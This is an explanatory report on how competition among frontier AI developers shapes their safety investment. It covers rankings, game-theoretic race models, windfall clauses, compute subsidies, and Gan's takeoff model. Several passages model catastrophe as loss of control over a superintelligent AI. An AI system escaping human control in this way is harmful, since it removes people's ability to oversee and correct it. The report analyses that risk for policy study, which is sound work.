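# How the Number, Identity and Ties of AI Developers Affect Safety

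## The organisations that build advanced AI and the incentives they face

Frontier developers are the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are roughly a dozen of them, nearly all companies in the United States and China, and they compete for the same customers, engineers and computer chips. Each also decides on its safety investment, which is how much money, computing power and staff time it uses, and how much delay it accepts, to keep its models from doing harm. Economists and AI researchers have asked whether a developer with many close rivals invests less in safety than one with few, whether a start-up behaves differently from a division of a large firm, and whether companies that compete this hard could still agree to hold back.

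### Who builds frontier models

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models, both began as small research groups. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). OpenAI's last private funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Both companies still resemble start-ups in having a single business, AI.

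The large technology firms have other income to fall back on. Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, builds the Gemini models, and Meta builds the Muse models. Microsoft and Amazon entered the field mainly as investors and suppliers of computing power, but both now train their own models. xAI, which makes Grok, belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

In China, Alibaba (an online retailer and cloud provider) and Xiaomi (a phone maker) compete with specialists such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (which also trades as Z.ai). The Chinese developers make many of their models open-weight, meaning that they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify the models. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are smaller and sell mostly to businesses and governments. Former OpenAI executives started two of the newer companies, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence.

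Investors give developers capital in exchange for shares, and sometimes a say in how the company is run. Chip makers, above all Nvidia, design the processors that developers use to train and run their models. Consultancies help other companies choose AI products and fit them into their work. Third-party auditors and evaluators test models or check developers' safety practices.

These categories overlap more each year, and a company can easily be another's supplier, customer and rival at once. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports, for example, that Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion, that Google sells its own chips to nearly 100 outside customers, and that Apple builds its AI features on Google's Gemini.

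### How close the competition is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

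The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, and suggests fiercer competition as one possible interpretation. That description overstates the turnover between companies, because OpenAI often overtook its own models. Based on the release dates Epoch AI gives in a later edition of the index, the lead passed from one company to another nine times. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ever led, and OpenAI led for about four fifths of the time.

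Some of the leads were also very small. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change at the top, even one within the margin of error. In the earlier edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points. In the later edition, Fable 5 is ahead by 0.8 points, but both scores have an uncertainty of about three points either way, so it is unclear which company led in June 2026.

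Behind the leaders comes a fairly dense pack. The table gives each developer's best score among models released by 2 August 2026.

| Developer | Best-scoring model | Score (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 |
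| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 |

Eight developers were within nine points of one another. By comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points in 2026, or about four months.

The order has changed since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that by mid-November Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon was leading a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days. Parekh puts Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra level on Epoch's index, at about 174. Which company is ahead also depends on the skill being tested. When OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra took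 first place overall, Anthropic's best model was still three points better at software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 12 major releases by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks to 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year.

### What rewards safety investment, and what punishes it

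*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) comes closest to a standard account of these incentives. All three authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation, so they were describing pressures on their own employer. They describe a developer as acting responsibly when it tests a system for safety and security, studies the likely social effects before release, delays release until it has evidence that the risk is tolerable, and drops projects that fail the test.

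Before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, outside evaluators tested it, including Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms: Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos, which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, released the same month, had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and that OpenAI restricted it to security customers it had approved. Such measures take staff time or turn away willing buyers.

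A company that seeks only profit still has reasons to bear such costs. Customers who can tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay more for the safe one. A bad accident damages the company's reputation. Courts can make the company pay for the harm, and a regulator can fine it or tighten the rules for the whole industry. Askell and colleagues add that many of the people who run companies would rather not hurt anyone. For most of their argument, they still assume as a worst case that developers seek only profit, but they warn that repeating this assumption could help make it true.

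They think all of these rewards are weaker in AI than in older industries. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software. The developer itself may not know how risky its model is, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety. Regulators have the same difficulty judging the risk, and an AI company can move to another country. Customers, courts and regulators often act after the damage, which is too late if the damage is irreversible or if one company has suddenly moved years ahead of the others in capability.

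In 2019 few laws dealt specifically with AI. Hashim and colleagues report that by November 2026 California had published proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, and that an updated bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, contained a new category of catastrophic risk. Nobody can be punished under these proposals yet, but a developer that expects them to pass has a reason to prepare.

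Safety also costs developers money, both in direct spending on testing, data and research and in lost revenue from products they limit or never build. Askell and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car with a capped speed and a facial recognition system that a company refuses to sell. The largest cost may come from delay, because the first developer to release a capability can gain extra profit or market share. A developer can gain this first-mover advantage by keeping its methods secret, by winning customers who then find it inconvenient to switch, and by securing scarce chips, data and talent before its rivals.

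How large this advantage is in AI remains uncertain. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes with customers, and Askell and colleagues cite business research in which those benefits often outweigh the gains of going first. Their own analysis covers the more pessimistic case, in which being first is worth at least a moderate amount. The median lead in the Epoch figures is seven weeks, which is hardly an entrenched position and should make the lead less valuable. But a developer with that lead would lose all of it by holding a finished model back for seven weeks of extra testing.

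The race could also go on indefinitely, with each company trying to stay ahead of the others. Askell and colleagues argue that companies would still feel pressure to hurry in that case, as long as the gaps between them were small. A company with a big lead can take the time to be careful.

### Harm to outsiders, and the race to the bottom

Two separate mechanisms can push safety investment below the level that society would choose, and only one of them needs a rival.

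The first is the safety externality, the part of the harm from a developer's risk-taking that the developer does not count because it falls on rivals and the public. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. With AI, the harm can fall mainly on people other than the buyer. If a court buys biased software to predict reoffending, for example, the accused person suffers.

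The problem is worse for large disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a release carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost $200 billion, and the developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer counts only $200 million of it. A safeguard that removes the risk for $500 million would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the developer, even if the developer were a monopolist.

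The second mechanism, the race to the bottom, does depend on competitors. Each developer cuts safety investment because its rivals do, or may, until all of them invest less than they would have chosen together. If one company moves staff and computing power from safety to speed, its chance of being first goes up and everyone else's goes down. The others then cut safety to win back their position, and they all end up roughly where they started in the ranking, with riskier products. In the worst case, according to Askell and colleagues, winning is barely worth it by the end. A company might release a system it considers worse than no system at all if it believes a rival's version would be worse still.

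This argument assumes that safety work and faster development draw on the same resources, and that a dollar spent on safety speeds up development less than a dollar spent elsewhere. The pressure to cut safety work is weaker when that work also makes a model more useful.

Drug companies also race one another, but they generally do not sell untested drugs. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have raised the "bottom" in older industries to a level that most people accept. Competition that leaves every company worse off is bad when it harms people outside the sale, but it can also do good, as in a price war, where buyers gain from the sellers' losses. The AI industry had something like a price war in November 2026, when Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 below its predecessor and, a week later, OpenAI cut the standard rates for its Astra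 model by 20 per cent, as described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

### Two games with different answers

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model for this kind of trap. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to invest in safety or cut it. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

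| | B invests | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B invests, A gets 4 by cutting and 3 by investing. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 0 by investing. Cutting is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both cut and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by investing. More trust does not help. If B invests with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from investing and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from cutting, so cutting is better for every value of *p*.

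If the payoff for cutting alone falls from 4 to 2, A does better to invest when B invests (3 against 2). If B cuts, A still does better to cut (1 against 0). This is a coordination game known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but can only catch a rabbit each on their own. It has two stable outcomes, one where both invest and one where both cut, and both sides prefer the first. A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B to invest. If A thinks B will invest with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* for investing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, for cutting, so A should invest whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

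The two games call for different remedies. The prisoner's dilemma requires somebody to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine, while in the coordination game good evidence of what the other side is doing can be enough for each side. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse. They name five conditions that favour restraint, all of which appear in the arithmetic above: more trust, a higher payoff when both invest, a smaller loss from investing alone, a smaller gain from cutting alone, and a worse result when both cut.

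Many people assume that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, argued in 2024 that any agreement between the United States and China to hold back would be unstable, because the temptation to break out would be too strong. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the assumption with a small model in which two sides each choose whether to build a superintelligent AI. If neither builds, both get zero. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains *W*, and a side that loses the race loses *W*. But the winner has a probability *q* of losing control of its AI, a disaster in which both sides lose *D*.

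A side that builds while the other refrains can then expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. If this is above zero, building is the better choice whatever the other side does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below zero, each side prefers to refrain as long as the other refrains. The threshold is *q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*). Someone who considers the disaster nine times as bad as winning is good should therefore prefer mutual restraint once *q* exceeds 10 per cent; if the two are equally large, the threshold is 50 per cent. The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, which is surprising, since fear of losing is the usual argument for racing. That fear still matters because it makes refraining alone more painful, and so raises the trust each side needs.

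The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. It is hard to know how much weight to give these statements. The threshold depends on how much each person values winning, and one commenter on the essay objects that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing within their lifetime may value winning very highly. The developers also need to agree, because if one puts *q* below its threshold, it will build regardless, and a more worried rival that knows this does best to build as well.

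The safety externality also limits where this model applies. Restraint becomes attractive in the model because the disaster harms the winner too. Harms that fall on other people, such as biased court software or lost jobs, do little or nothing to reduce the payoff from being the only developer to cut corners. The prisoner's dilemma, or plain indifference, seems to describe those cases better, even if developers are in a coordination game about losing control of a superintelligent AI.

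Real developers also compete repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues note that repetition generally helps. A company that expects to face the same rivals at the next release can reward their restraint and retaliate when they cut corners on safety, which makes a repeated prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt. With 44 releases in a year, there are many rounds. Very rapid progress would remove this advantage, since a company that expects one decisive leap has no later round to consider. Rewarding and retaliating also depend on rivals being able to see what the others are doing. A fall in safety spending is much harder to observe from outside than a new model, and if an agreement is vague, the parties may not be able to tell whether anyone has broken it.

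## Models of how the number of developers affects safety

The games in the previous section have only two players, so they cannot show the effect of adding a third or a tenth developer. In most models with more players, risk rises with the number of developers. The reason differs between models, and in several of them the effect disappears or reverses under some conditions.

### The lead over the runner-up

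Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, introduced the model that a lot of later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number that stands for its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

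A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Here *e*, for "enmity", is how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and has chosen safety level *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. That is also its chance of a safe win, and so its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/*e* without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If Δ/*e* is above 1, the leader can take every precaution and still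 win.

If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the *n* capabilities divide that interval into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the expected lead is 1/(*n* + 1). When enmity is 1, expected safety is therefore 1/3 for two teams and 1/6 for five, and the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 83 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula for the chance of disaster in this case, 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), where *µ* is the top of the capability range and *e* is enmity, gives the same figures.

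In this model, the number of teams matters only because the capability gap between the top two tends to be smaller when there are more teams. Once capabilities are fixed, a merger between the third and fourth teams has no effect on safety, but the departure of the runner-up makes the leader safer. Two equally capable teams with any enmity between them take no precautions, so having few developers is little reassurance if the top two are level, as OpenAI and Anthropic roughly were on Epoch AI's index in June 2026.

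### When more teams do not raise the risk

With *µ* = 1, a team gains as much by dropping all its precautions as the best possible team gains from its talent. A higher *µ* makes talent matter more. Armstrong and colleagues vary *µ* and what the teams know about capabilities. The table shows results from their formulas with enmity set to one half.

| What each team knows | *µ* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 6, two teams | *µ* = 6, five teams |
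|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

In the middle row, where each team knows only its own capability, having more teams lowers the chance of disaster when capability matters a lot. A team then takes risks only if its capability is low. Because the most capable team wins, the winner takes risks only if every team's capability is low, which is less likely with five teams than with two.

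In the top row, extra teams make no difference until there are more than *µ*/*e* of them. At *µ* = 6, a thirteenth team would be the first to create any risk. (Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this case, but their own formula gives zero up to that number.)

Frontier developers are probably closest to the bottom row, where adding teams always makes things worse. They see each other's products and test scores within weeks, although they can hide unreleased models for longer.

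The table also shows ignorance as the safest condition. Armstrong and colleagues call this surprising, and later work disputes it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a 2022 model in which publicly revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

### Giving away part of the prize

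If enmity drives the risk, one remedy is to make losing less painful. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", mainly out of concern for fairness. Under the clause, AI developers promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added the clause to the Armstrong model to study its effect on safety.

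Suppose the winner gives away a share *t* of the prize, and *a* measures how much the developers dislike that use of the money, on the same scale as enmity, *e*. A safe win is then worth 1 − *ta* to the winner, and the gap between winning and losing shrinks to (1 − *t*)*e*. Dividing this gap by the value of a safe win gives the effective enmity, *e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *ta*), which replaces *e* in the formula for the winner's safety.

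If two developers with *µ* = 1 and full enmity pledge half the prize to causes with *a* = 0.4, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 49 per cent. Each developer's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28, even though the winner gives half the prize away, because the lower chance of disaster more than makes up for the smaller prize. Bova and colleagues find that this benefit is greatest when the race is most dangerous, and that developers would rarely want to withdraw after learning where they stand.

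The clause has no effect if developers consider the donations as bad as a disaster (*a* = 1). Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody gives up money alone. Enforcement is harder, because a company that has just built a transformative AI may be powerful enough to disrupt a court case against it. The model also treats the prize as something the winner can divide and give away, which fits profits better than the power or prestige of being first.

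### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, unlike the teams in Armstrong's model, which have no budgets. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Spending more on safety lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI.

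In the model, fragmentation means spreading the same industry-wide resources over more firms. Each firm then puts a larger part of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the chance of doom, given AGI, goes up. Because the industry gains no chips or engineers, the whole increase in risk comes from how firms use the resources it already had.

Above a critical number of firms in the model, the firms race to reach AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

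Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom is worth −100 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 60 per cent. The expected value of building AGI is then 40 − 60 = −20, so each firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if a rival is going to build it at the same risk, the firm can expect −60 from losing and −20 from winning, so it tries to win. The difference of 40 does not depend on how bad doom is, because the firm faces the same risk of doom in both cases. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result, in which the players race as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe.

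That is compatible with *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which a large enough disaster made mutual restraint attractive, because restraint there depended on trusting the other side to refrain. That trust is harder to justify with more developers. If each rival independently refrains with probability 90 per cent, a developer with one rival can be 90 per cent sure that nobody else will build, but a developer with nine rivals can be only 39 per cent sure.

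More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but they raise or lower the chance of doom depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to the Harris article, extra resources lower it in markets with few firms, where developers can use them to improve safety as well as capability. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cap on computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could increase the risk in an industry that is already concentrated.

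It is hard to say which side of the cut-off today's industry is on, because that depends on how much developers think AGI is worth to them and how likely they think doom is, and their public statements are weak evidence of either. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors say only that consolidation, meaning the concentration of resources in fewer firms, can improve welfare "in some environments".

### Cheaper computing power

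Jensen and colleagues also find that extra resources can help or hurt, but in their model the answer depends on technology. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance *p* and safety *s*, where *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster:

*p* = *B* *X*ₚ^*β* and *s* = *A* *X*ₛ^*α* *p*^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents *α* and *β* describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The important parameter is *θ*, which measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

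If a developer multiplies both amounts by *c*, its safety changes by a factor of *c*^(*α* − *θβ*). Cheaper computing power therefore raises safety only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, a developer starts with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, and a price cut lets it use four times as much computing power for each purpose. Its chance rises to 85 per cent if *θ* is 0.5 but falls to 74 per cent if *θ* is 1.5, because in the second case the system's capabilities grow faster than the developer's ability to control it.

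Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a low or even negative *θ*, since few people would buy a fast car that crashes. Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues also assume that safety improves smoothly with computing power. They base this on results from some AI safety benchmarks and acknowledge that far less research exists on it than on performance.

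They then consider subsidies for one developer. A large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as one wishes, provided a disaster would harm the developers. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead, like the leader in Armstrong's model, that it no longer needs to concentrate on performance. But a small subsidy to a developer that is behind can reduce safety, because it can narrow the gap and make both developers cut corners.

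Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the outcome worse, while subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious usually helps. "Safety-conscious" here means only that the developer believes safety is expensive to achieve. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases by computer, so they may not hold for every combination of values.

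### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A developer that speeds up reduces its rivals' chance of winning and exposes them to a danger that it only partly takes into account. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two effects and estimates the size of each.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Another 5 per cent always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future value of all of them. The hazard rate, the monthly chance of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, rises with capability and the pace of development, and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research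 at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds.

Delay therefore lets the developer reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also means spending more months at each dangerous level. Gan defines the value of a month, *V*, as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay.

Consider one of *N* equal developers deciding whether to take an extra month. Only its own part of the industry slows down, so the shared hazard falls by *V*/*N*. In return, it gives up *r* because it receives its profits later. It also gives up *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Here *π* is the prize as a share of the industry's final value, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds. Multiplying everything by *N* shows that a racing developer accepts the delay only if

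*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the same limit for every developer. All developers then slow down together, so the full *V* counts and nobody's odds change. The condition becomes *V* ≥ *r*.

With three developers, Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. A racing developer would then delay by a month only if that reduced the hazard by at least about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times the reduction the industry would require under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 percentage points. The table shows the consequences.

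| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
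| Three developers, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule comes close to a complete halt. Development still finishes in less than six years because Gan assumes the total supply of computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually becomes a large amount. A rule that governments would tolerate for only a year reduces the risk much less, leaving a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

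The comparison between two and five developers assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not grow with the number of developers. This isolates the effect of their incentives but ignores that more developers means more places where an accident can start. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all avoid it is 81 per cent with two developers and 59 per cent with five. When Gan instead gives each developer its own fixed hazard, individual developers may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in every case he calculated, from one developer to five.

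### Restraint by one developer, and by all

If one of the three developers in Gan's model adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06 per cent on its own, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three. Milder restraint has a similar relative effect. If one developer cuts its share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do.

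Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will follow, arguing in the Harris article that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to doing so. Gan finds that when one of *N* equal developers slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each developer keeps regardless of who wins. Otherwise they speed up. With two developers, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. A cautious company can therefore expect less imitation in an industry with more developers.

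Gan's most unexpected result is that competition among any number of developers would be as slow as coordination if every developer published its capability findings immediately. All would work from the same frontier, so nobody could get ahead. One developer's research would also speed up everyone's arrival and add to everyone's danger in the same proportion, so that developer would have no reason to go faster than the common rule.

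Real openness is much weaker than this. A developer that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that holds back some of its research has a private reason to hurry. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, can also use published findings. An open-weight model usually comes out after its developer has finished training it, and the weights alone do not reveal every method used to make it. In Gan's model, catastrophe means loss of control over an AI. Openness looks more dangerous if criminals or terrorists using what developers publish is also a concern.

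Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains just as much from speeding up. It could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If all three developers in his model raised their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. They would offset part of the gain by putting the other 75 per cent into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent.

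A fall of 21 points is still substantial, and larger than the 18 points gained when one developer all but stops its research. Whether the Accord leads to anything like a fivefold increase in safety work is a separate question, and Gan does not try to measure how well the Accord's audits will work.

### What Gan's figures depend on

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The number of companies and the estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the risk to 40 per cent come from the same example. He then assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and chose *κ* to produce that share. The model's findings are how far those same developers would slow down under other arrangements.

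How much the contest contributes to the risk is also uncertain. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it after developers have been made to count all the danger that their own research adds closes only 39 per cent. The two figures average 65 per cent. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the average falls to 44 per cent, and the uncounted danger becomes the larger cause.

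No value of *κ* can explain why developers would spend half their computing power on research if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent. Either condition could plausibly hold. Gan cites published forecasts with median takeoff periods of 9 to 18 months, and surveys in which AI researchers give median catastrophe probabilities of 5 to 10 per cent. He argues that his figure for the chance of catastrophe should be higher than the researchers' because it applies only to a takeoff at full speed.

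The race can continue despite the breakdown. If *κ* stays at its original value, a takeoff that would last 9 or 12 months at the assumed research share leads to an even faster race, with 95 per cent of computing power in research. At very low risk, developers put more than 50 per cent into research even without a contest, only because they want their profits sooner.

The assumption that time makes AI safer matters more. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and developers would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan's model also leaves out the income that developers earn from customers during the takeoff period, and each developer picks one research share and keeps it. Armstrong's race is a single round too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out that this means developers cannot observe and respond to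 one another, as they do in newer models such as Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

### The case against consolidation

Taken at face value, these models imply that fewer developers would be safer. In Gan's example, going from three developers to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. With a single developer, his formula reduces to *V* ≥ *r*, the same condition as under a common rule, because a monopolist has no rival to overtake and bears all the danger that falls on the industry.

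A monopolist would still neglect the risk it imposes on everyone else, for the reasons given in the previous section. In Gan's model, the future value belongs to the developers, and he notes that losses to the public would change which speed is best. A monopolist would also have no competitor of similar skill to find faults in its AI models or dispute its claims about them. The theoretical models largely leave out this loss of scrutiny, since most of them assume that developers know exactly how much risk they are taking, which an overconfident company does not.

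*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) raises a larger, political objection. It describes a scenario in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy and become part of the security state. They could punish a country or firm by cutting off access to software it depended on. Once AI and robots could do most work, the elites who controlled them would no longer need the rest of the population as workers or soldiers, and would have less reason to support public education or democratic institutions. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, but considers competition policy a critical tool for preventing it. The models above seem to recommend the opposite.

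The best reply to the concern that having fewer developers concentrates power is that a race may not prevent this either. In Armstrong's model, one team wins no matter how many start. If being first is that decisive, a race among ten developers ends with one dominant company, as a race between two does, but the winner has probably taken fewer precautions. Competition policy that kept more developers in the race would then not protect anyone from the winner's power.

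This reply weakens as the advantage of being first shrinks. Carvalho's first concern, that market power could turn into political power, also depends on how hard it is to catch up with the leaders. If customers can switch easily and rivals catch up within weeks, as the recent turnover on Epoch AI's index suggests, several developers can survive and keep one another in check. But the race is then also less intense, which weakens the safety argument for having fewer developers. In Gan's calculations with three developers, halving the value of a head start lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent, slightly below the level reached by removing one developer.

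In theory, a common rule would avoid the choice, since it gives three separate companies the same chance of catastrophe as a single one. American antitrust law might not forbid such a rule outright. Gan notes that the Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting instead of banning them automatically. Consolidation still has one practical advantage, because a single company has nobody to cheat, while each developer under a common rule could improve its odds by secretly speeding up.

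## Models in which developers respond to one another over time

In most of the models in the previous section, each developer chooses once and cannot react to its rivals. Real developers watch each other's releases and can change their plans within weeks. Whether being able to react makes them more careful depends on what they can see and how soon.

### Releasing now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that each have a model ready and must decide when to release it. A firm can release at once, or spend the first of two periods testing and release in the second if the tests find nothing wrong. Neither firm knows beforehand whether its model is safe. Release reveals this, because an unsafe model does harm as soon as it comes out, and its developer then withdraws it. Tests catch an unsafe model with probability *β* and never reject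 a safe one.

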